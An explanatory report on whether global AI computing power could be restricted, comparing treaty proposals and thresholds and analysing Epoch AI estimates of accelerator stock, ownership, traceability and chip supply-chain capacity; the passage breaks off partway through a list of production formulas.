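# Can the world's AI computing power be cut? What chip supply and factory capacity data show

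## What would a global compute restriction limit, and what would count as success?

A global compute restriction is an international limit on the hardware that trains and runs advanced artificial intelligence. "Compute" means processing power, and most of the compute behind today's AI comes from one class of chip, the accelerator. Researchers who want to slow or halt the development of very capable AI have proposed several kinds of restriction. Most would leave chips where they are and police their use, but some would ration the chips that factories make, and some researchers have considered destroying existing chips. These measures would affect the world's supply of compute very differently, so a claim that governments could "cut AI compute by 90%" means little unless the speaker specifies the measure and what the 90% is a share of.

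### Accelerators and how to count them

An accelerator (or AI chip) is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are familiar examples. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 at the time. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, estimates that such chips are tens to thousands of times better than ordinary processors at AI work. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so owners keep them in data centres with heavy cooling and dedicated electrical infrastructure.

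Training a model, which means setting its internal parameters, is a single computation that can occupy many thousands of these chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips every time somebody uses it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. People who want to restrain AI look to hardware because AI depends on it and because inspectors can count chips, whereas software is easy to copy and move across borders. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

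Proposals use two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total arithmetic in a computation, such as one training run. FLOP/s measures how much arithmetic a chip or cluster can do each second. A limit in FLOP therefore applies to a single computation, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to the hardware or how fast it runs.

Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so counting chips alone would mislead. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit by 16-bit arithmetic, at 989 trillion operations per second. It also gives a score that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, which for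 the H100 is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing that score by 8 gives roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A newer chip with a peak of 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second would count as about two H100e, and ten thousand of them as about 20,000. The two definitions agree only for chips that run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Peak speed is an imperfect measure of how much useful work a chip can do. A chip can be idle until data arrives from memory, and a large training run also depends on fast links between chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore suggest using memory and interconnect speed as secondary checks. Scher and colleagues agree that these factors matter but think operations per second matter most.

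### Stock, flow and four kinds of restriction

The compute stock is all the accelerators that exist and can work on a given date. On the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use, it comes to some 20 million chips. The production flow is the new capacity that makers deliver in a quarter or a year. Chips leave the stock through retirement, which covers failure, replacement and deliberate decommissioning. One identity ties these together:

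**next year's stock = this year's stock + production − retirements**

A restriction can act on any of the terms on the right, or on none of them.

A cap on production growth holds the flow of new chips at some level. The stock still grows while deliveries exceed retirements, but more slowly. A halt to production cuts the flow to zero, and the stock then shrinks as fast as old chips are retired. Decommissioning raises retirements directly and is the only quick way to shrink the stock below today's level, but new deliveries can replace the removed chips if production continues.

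Limits on use leave existing chips in place and factories running, but bar owners from using the chips for certain jobs, or allow those jobs only under inspection or licence. Aguirre describes hardware features that could enforce such limits. A chip might connect only with other chips on an approved list, or run for a fixed amount of computation and then stop until a regulator renews its permission. Such limits could in principle end frontier training even while the world's compute stock kept growing.

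### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty with commentary. MIRI is a research organisation that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that runs the agreement. They would form its first Executive Council, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections.

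The draft's central provision would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and partly to allow for better algorithms, which by the estimate they use reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year.

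Article V would require every set of chips above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility open to inspection within 120 days of the agreement's start, because limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold follows from the training limits. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner could therefore do a training run in the monitored range on undeclared hardware, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one. The definition also has a memory limit and covers chips in separate places if fast network links connect them, so that an owner cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips across sites.

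Parties may be unable to meet the 120-day deadline in Article V. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. In their appendix, authorities register the largest clusters on the first day but don't register clusters of 16 H100e until the second year, well after the deadline.

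Under the draft, a broken or surplus accelerator would still count as working until the Technical Body certified its destruction. This would prevent owners from writing off chips on paper while keeping them.

Under Article VI, which covers production, inspectors would track each new accelerator from the fabrication of its processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor) through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared facility. A plant where this tracking proved impossible would have to stop making AI chips until the Technical Body accepted its arrangements. Chip sales between member states would normally be allowed, but any transfer of chip-making equipment would need the Executive Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues say the rules differ because a factory can supply chips for many years, while a chip matters for only a few.

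The same article contains the closest thing in the draft to a supply target. Under it, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", with room for replacing old ones and for "modest expansion", but it sets no number. The world's compute stock could therefore grow even if the Council used this power in full. The limits are meant to stop a member from accumulating chips or factories that would shorten its breakout time, which is the time a state or company would need to regain a given amount of unrestricted compute after leaving or breaking the agreement. (Scher and colleagues measure breakout time up to the completion of a superintelligence.)

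Scher and colleagues suggest a total ban on producing new AI chips only as a fallback, in case monitoring factories and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Fewer chips would be diverted, but the ban would also prevent any harmless uses those chips might have had. Someone would still have to inspect the plants to confirm that they had closed or were making only other products.

They also consider destroying the existing stock of chips. They concede that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave others ample time to intervene. They reject the idea because they believe tracking and verification can work, which means the longer breakout time is not clearly worth the loss. Their approach therefore depends heavily on verification. Where verification fails, Article VII would require the chips to be powered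 off under monitoring, so a limit on use would in effect remove the compute while leaving the hardware intact.

### How the thresholds compare

Three other proposals set numerical limits. Under Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the US government would first ask companies that are based in the country, do business there or use its chips to stop training above 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would also have to be registered. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which combines hardware controls, chip tracking, export controls and production quotas. *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in April 2025, is the last of the three. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Its conversions into H100e use an H100's 16-bit speed and would be half as large for 8-bit operations.

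| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed prohibited above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100e |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100e) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100e) |
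| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals cite, which would trigger closer scrutiny. They would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly.

The MIRI ceiling on training is a thousand times lower than those in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and its monitoring covers even machines that would fit in a small room. No row in the table limits the world's total compute, so a country could own any number of accelerators and still comply if it kept its training runs and clusters within the rules. Of the eight proposals whose measures Koopmanschap and Barten sorted, only the MIRI draft and the Compute Pause Button include caps on chip production, and neither gives a figure. A large percentage cut in the world's compute would therefore go further than the best-known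 proposals, although the MIRI fallback would eventually amount to one.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump rejected it, citing competition with China, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next flagship model and called for federal law. The same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which A News reported would rest partly on a measure of how well models predict text. These limits would apply to models and would not restrict chip supply. In early December,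 iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) described Trump as still holding that nobody can slow the technology's development.

### Ninety per cent of what?

The size of a reduction can be measured against two baselines. The trend baseline is the stock that would have existed without the restriction, and the present-level baseline is the stock on the day the restriction begins. The two give very different results when the stock is growing quickly. Suppose a stock of 100 units would double every year, and a tenth of the chips retire annually. To stay on trend, makers must deliver 110 units in the first year, 10 to replace the retired chips and 100 for growth. Delivering only the 10 replacements would keep the stock at its present level.

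| Measure, from the first day | Stock after three years | Against the trend | Against the present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction, or limits on use only | 800 | no change | +700% |
| Production frozen at 110 units a year | 371 | −54% | +271% |
| Production halted | 73 | −91% | −27% |
| Production halted and 90% of chips decommissioned at once | 7 | −99% | −93% |

A halt achieves a "90% cut" relative to the trend in just under three years, without anyone switching off a working chip. By then, the stock is barely a quarter below its present level.

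If the unrestricted stock multiplies by *g* each year and a share *r* of the chips retires annually, then *t* years after a halt the cut against the trend is 1 − ((1 − *r*)/*g*)ᵗ, and the cut against the present level is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With the numbers above, the cut against the present level reaches 90% after nearly 22 years. If a third of the chips retired each year, it would take under six. Without decommissioning, the time needed to meet a present-level target therefore depends almost entirely on how long accelerators last, while a trend target depends heavily on a forecast of growth.

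Nobody can observe the trend baseline once a restriction is in force, and if demand for AI would have slumped anyway, part of the apparent cut would have happened without the restriction. Inspectors can at least try to count the present level, but it changes during negotiations. In the example, a one-year delay doubles it, so the same 90% cut would leave twice as many chips in the world.

The best baseline depends on the worry. The trend is a reasonable comparison for someone who wants to slow the growth of training runs, but someone who fears a secret project should care about absolute amounts. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, so old chips are worth tracking down even if new ones will soon make up most of the total. A fixed number of hidden accelerators can do the same computation next year as this year,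 however many others are built. That seems right, and it counts against resting a case for safety on trend percentages alone.

### Achievable and durable

A reduction is achievable if the supply chain allows a cut of a stated size, measured against a chosen baseline, by a stated date. The case for optimism rests on the concentration of chip production. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* claims that "It would be simple to stop the production of new AI chips", since a handful of firms control the critical steps and a rival supply chain would probably take over a decade to build. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise judge a halt feasible because there are so few chip factories, packaging plants, HBM producers and suppliers of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Having few firms makes an order to stop easier to deliver and check, but estimating the reduction also requires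 knowing how many chips already exist and how long they will keep working.

To be durable, a reduction must survive both hidden stock and restarted production. Hidden stock consists of accelerators that their owners never declare and keep running outside the regime. A stopped factory that still has its machines and staff may resume production soon enough to matter. This is why the MIRI draft would require a departing member to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

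The third is substitution. Factories that now make other products might switch to accelerators, developers might turn to chips outside the definition, or better algorithms might do the same work with less hardware. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, it would take a little over two years after a 90% cut in compute for developers to be able to train models as capable as the best they could have trained before it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

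A measure can meet just one of the two tests, achievability and durability. For example, a production halt that took hold in a month but collapsed in its second year would meet only the first. Whether governments would ever agree to a restriction is a separate question.

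## How much accelerator compute exists, and how much of it can be traced?

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that companies had sold accelerators with a total capacity of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same data to examine how much hardware inspectors could trace. The estimate is good enough to describe how fast the industry is growing, but it is much less useful for checking whether anyone has kept chips back, because an error of one per cent would be about 200,000 H100e, as much as a big training cluster.

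### From revenue to H100e

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data, and the company reports more about its sales than its rivals do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures sets out the calculation for Nvidia:

1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing. Networking equipment, which links chips together, is a separate item in the accounts.
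2. Subtract the 1% to 5% that probably comes from software and cloud services.
3. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors on earnings calls.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get a number of chips.
5. Convert that number into H100e.

The prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so its revenue also includes other parts. Epoch therefore uses a range for each price and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its range and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results gives the error range.

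In Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, for example, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, revenue from data-centre computing was $102.3 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. About 13% of that hardware revenue came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. $11 billion came from Blackwell, a new generation of chips that went on sale late in the period. The remaining $75.3 billion came from H100s and H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation and count as one H100e each.

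| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3bn | $25,000–32,000 | 2.7m (2.3–3.1m) | 1 | 2.7m (2.3–3.1m) |
| Blackwell | $11bn | $33,000–42,000 | 0.30m (0.26–0.33m) | 2.53 | 0.75m (0.66–0.84m) |
| H20 | $12.9bn | $10,000–15,000 | 1.1m (0.8–1.3m) | 0.15 | 0.16m (0.13–0.20m) |
| All | $99.2bn | | 4.0m (3.4–4.7m) | | 3.6m (3.1–4.1m) |

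The Blackwell conversion factor comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The H20 factor comes from comparing its reported score of 2,368 with the H100's 15,824, where the score is processing speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed. The low end of each range combines the lowest hardware revenue with the highest price, and the high end does the reverse.

The result is 3.6 million H100e, give or take about 15%. That range is too narrow because the example treats the split among products as known. The split matters a lot, since the H20 brought in more revenue than Blackwell but added only about a fifth as much compute. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, most intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and most cover one chip model in one quarter.

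Huang has provided a rare check on the method by disclosing that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two processor dies in each package separately.) Epoch had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. Each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, so the Blackwell error outweighs the Hopper error, and Epoch's total in H100e is about 7% below Huang's. That is impressively close for an estimate built from accounts and press reports, although Nvidia is the easiest company to estimate.

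### Why some designers are harder to count

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it makes. It buys them through Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, so Epoch's estimate starts with Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of that custom revenue, or around $12 billion.

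There is no public TPU price to divide this by. Epoch adds up the estimated cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. That range alone changes the estimated number of chips by around 40%. For the TPU v7, Epoch's middle price estimate is $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

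AMD has said that it earned more than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, but it usually reports this revenue together with that from its ordinary server processors. Epoch estimates that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025. The high end is 1.6 times the low end, before accounting for any uncertainty about prices.

Epoch has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. It first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based partly on satellite images of data centres that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e, so the first estimate was too high by about 700,000 H100e. That is roughly the capacity of the largest AI data centre Epoch knows of, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch now uses Amazon's number,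 but it still leaves out the newer Trainium3 and estimates only that Amazon made between 200,000 and a million older chips in 2024.

For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside estimates. Most analysts put the total for its main chip at 400,000 to 450,000 units in 2024, though the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. The estimates for 2025 differ more. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, a figure that Epoch suspects may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch settles on about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. This range looks too narrow because the sources differ fourfold, and the Commerce Department's figure would come to at most about 160,000 H100e.

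Errors in the smaller designers' figures have a limited effect on the world total, because Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. They matter more for estimates of a particular country's compute.

### The size of the stock and its growth

Epoch published its first count, more than 15 million H100e, on 8 January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts of power. By May the count had risen to about 20 million, mostly because Epoch added another quarter of sales. Epoch estimates that companies had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025, so about a fifth of the 20 million was sold in the last three months of the year.

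The most commonly quoted growth rate for AI compute is 3.3 times a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch fitted the trend to the compute sold each quarter, so the rate measures growth in production, although it is often described as growth in the world's computing capacity. The stock grew at a similar pace in 2025, when it roughly tripled.

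Sales growth has slowed since 2023. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. They had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, which raises the average since 2022. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

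After three years, quarterly sales would be 36 times higher at the older rate and about 16 times higher at the newer one. A production freeze would therefore appear to achieve far more against the trend baseline if its supporters used the older rate. The count of existing compute is also out of date. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 to 3.3 times those of 2025, the stock would reach between 50 and 65 million H100e by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the figures below use the count for the end of 2025.

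That count omits chips designed by Meta, Microsoft and Intel, and by start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch thinks all the designers it omits probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute (10% would be about two million H100e), but says its research on most of them is fairly shallow. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most others. The count also leaves out gaming chips, which some people use for small AI projects.

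Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. It argues that the effect is small because so much of the stock is new, and its growth figures support this. If the stock tripled in 2025 and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024, only about 1.7 million H100e date from before 2024. Scrapping all of them would reduce the total by less than a tenth, though 1.7 million H100e is still a very large amount of compute to lose track of.

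The total also includes many chips that were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, although by the end of the year it could do so within weeks. Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before the final owner receives them. If the average delay between sale and operation is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, only 12 million were. The remaining four to eight million H100e would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting power, and inspectors who visited only working data centres would have missed them.

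Nvidia's own unsold or undelivered stock is outside the count as well. It was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter gave their share as about two-thirds. This concentration would make a restriction easier, because governments could reach most of the stock through five American companies.

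Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that its ownership estimates are indirect. Nvidia says only that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, so Epoch adjusts outside analysts' estimates of how much each customer buys. For example, analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total 2024 revenue to Microsoft. Because data centres brought in 88% of that revenue, Microsoft's share of data-centre sales would be about 21%.

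Large customers also get discounts. If they make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, the ratio is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch raises its chip counts for these customers accordingly.

Epoch estimates other owners' holdings differently. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. CoreWeave reported adding 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of electrical power in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. It did not publish chip counts for 2025, so Epoch uses that ratio and the company's later power figures to estimate its purchases that year. Epoch puts CoreWeave's holdings at the end of 2025 at about 852,000 H100e and those of Elon Musk's company xAI at about 550,000.

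Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" to the companies that own them, but these figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e). The five large companies hold 71% of the total, or 14.3 million, and adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the traced amount to 15.7 million. The figure for China confirms that the unit is H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million units to Chinese owners, but Huawei alone made about 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025. In H100e, Huawei's chips come to 0.71 million and Nvidia's official sales to China to 0.40 million, which together almost exactly match the published number.

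A chip model's unit count can differ greatly from its capacity in H100e. In the second quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold an estimated 226,000 A100s, an older accelerator, equivalent to about 71,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* data. The 20.2 million figure therefore measures capacity, not the number of chips inspectors would need to find.

The remaining 4.5 million H100e includes the 1.12 million in China, which Epoch does not divide among companies. Much of the other 3.36 million probably belongs to "neoclouds", the dozens of smaller companies that, like CoreWeave, rent out AI chips. Some belongs to projects that governments outside the United States promote to build national AI capacity. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue from such projects in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.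 The 3.36 million also includes Tesla's chips, which the company says amount to 120,000 H100e, and most of the chips smuggled into China. Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025.

Many of these owners would be easy to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the 4.5 million chips could be traced with more work, leaving around a million untraced. This is a rough judgement, and elsewhere they say that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

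The untraced share affects what a restriction could achieve. If governments decommissioned every accelerator that Epoch can assign to a named company, they would remove 78% of the stock at the end of 2025. To remove 90% of that stock, they would also have to find and decommission more than half of the remaining 4.5 million H100e, whose owners the public data do not name.

The 15.7 million are also traced only in a loose sense. Epoch's analysts can say which company probably bought the chips, but they have not matched serial numbers to machines. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish who uses it or where it is. OpenAI, for example, could use about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and it rented virtually all of that from other companies.

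### A material balance for accelerators

Inspectors of nuclear facilities keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. They compare the amount that should be present with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The same calculation for accelerators would be:

**unaccounted for = produced − located − retired**

The result depends heavily on what "located" means. The facilities Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the world's AI compute, or about three million H100 equivalents, but Epoch was looking for the largest sites and did not attempt a full survey.

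| Chips treated as located | Amount | Unaccounted for, before retirements |
|---|---|---|
| Those in a facility Epoch has identified | 3.0m H100e | 17.2m H100e |
| Those assigned to a named company | 15.7m | 4.5m |
| Those assigned to a named company or to China as a whole | 16.8m | 3.4m |
| Those that Koopmanschap and Barten think could be traced | about 19m | about 1m |

Only the first row covers places that an inspector could visit. Under an agreement, the large companies would presumably declare their data centres, and the amount of compute with a known location would rise quickly. It would be harder to determine whether the declarations were complete.

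A 1% error in the production figure is about 200,000 H100e, or more than 12,000 clusters at the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e. To detect one missing cluster of that size from the world total, accountants would need to know production to better than one part in a million. Even the loosest hardware limit in the proposals, the 10²⁰ FLOP/s ceiling in *Keep the Future Human*, is about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed, or 0.25% of the stock.

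Two hundred thousand H100e is also enough to train a leading model. Colossus 1, one of xAI's two large data centres in Memphis, has around 300,000. Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single cluster of 200,000 H100e, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, could do that much computation in about 29 days. It would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half.

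The actual error is probably well above 1%, since Epoch's model was off by 8% and 15% on Nvidia's two main product lines. Suppose production is estimated at 20.2 million H100e, accurate to within 10%, and inspectors count 19 million and confirm that owners have scrapped another 0.5 million. That would leave 0.7 million unaccounted for. But true production could be anywhere from 18.2 to 22.2 million, so even if the inspectors counted every declared chip correctly, the amount missing could be anywhere from zero to 2.7 million.

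Governments could improve on Epoch's estimate if an agreement gave them access to records that Epoch does not have. Nvidia, Broadcom and the other suppliers know how many chips they shipped, and inspectors could compare their sales ledgers with factory records. The production figure might then be very accurate for every company that cooperated, so it seems unfair to assume that a future inspection system would have the same error as Epoch's estimate.

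Better sales records would be less useful for the rest of the balance, because many chips pass through server manufacturers and distributors before they reach their owners, and some are later resold. The MIRI draft's certificates of destruction would not help account for chips that owners had already thrown away. If nobody could document what happened to the 1.7 million H100e sold before 2024, the uncertainty from retirements alone could be several times the 200,000 in the example.

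The balance would work better for new chips, because inspectors could track them from the factory instead of reconstructing their history. That would limit the problem to chips made before the agreement started. At 2025 rates, each year of delay would triple that group.

### Finding data centres from outside

Inspectors could also look for undeclared data centres directly. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, which they equate to roughly 10,000 H100e. Such sites need far more cooling than an ordinary building of the same size. Detection becomes unreliable for smaller sites because they look more like other commercial buildings.

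This limit is 625 times the threshold in the MIRI draft. It falls between the hardware ceilings in *A Narrow Path* (about 5,000 H100e) and *Keep the Future Human* (about 50,000 H100e). Satellite searches could therefore help enforce the higher ceiling, but would be of little use for finding a cluster that fits in one room.

The number of places to check also rises steeply as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Even the higher totals include only buildings already labelled as data centres.

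The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also say that if owners are trying to avoid discovery, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out.

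A limit set in megawatts also allows more compute each time chips become more efficient. By Epoch's power estimates, 10 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 6,800 H100s, or about 4,800 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provide as much compute as around 12,000 H100s.

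## Where are accelerators made, and how much can the factories produce?

Factories offer a second way to estimate how many accelerators exist, because each one uses silicon, memory and packaging capacity. Governments would also enforce a halt to production at the factories. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the processors. The whole industry buys its high-bandwidth memory from three firms.

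### From wafer to server

Production begins with a silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across. Machines in a TSMC fab build circuits on it layer by layer and print the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. Each finished wafer yields at most dozens of processor dies. The leading accelerators use TSMC's 3 nm or 5 nm processes, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at that level. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) counts only Samsung and Intel as TSMC's competitors.

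SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then uses its CoWoS packaging process to place the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very dense wiring, and mount the interposer on a base. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and memory.

TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona but has to fly them to Taiwan because all its packaging capacity is there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. TSMC's newest packaging sites include AP7 in Chiayi and AP8 in Tainan.

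Testing comes next and is taking longer with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the older Hopper chips, and that Rubin, Blackwell's successor, takes up to seven times as long. Finally, server manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and build them into machines.

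| Step | Firms and known locations | What a halt there would stop |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | New machines, but not fabs that already have them |
| Advanced logic | TSMC (Taiwan and Arizona), with about 90% of capacity; Samsung; Intel | Nearly all leading accelerators, and most advanced phone and PC processors |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all leading accelerators and little else |
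| CoWoS packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), with some overflow to other packagers | Most accelerators and some server processors |
| Test and server assembly | A larger group of contractors | Deliveries, but not the making of chips |

A firm can run several plants for the same step, so inspectors would have more sites to visit than the table has names.

The effect of a halt would also depend on which stage of production governments stopped. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. If governments stopped only the fabs, the rest of the supply chain could keep delivering for about ten weeks. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to roughly 4 million H100e. At that rate, ten weeks of sales would be about 3 million H100e.

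### The bottleneck rule

An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another:

**output = the smallest of the numbers of accelerators that logic, HBM and packaging each allow**

Epoch AI's formulas, turned round, give the three numbers:

- **Logic:** wafers × sets of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work
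- **HBM:** gigabytes available ÷ gigabytes per accelerator × share of packages that work
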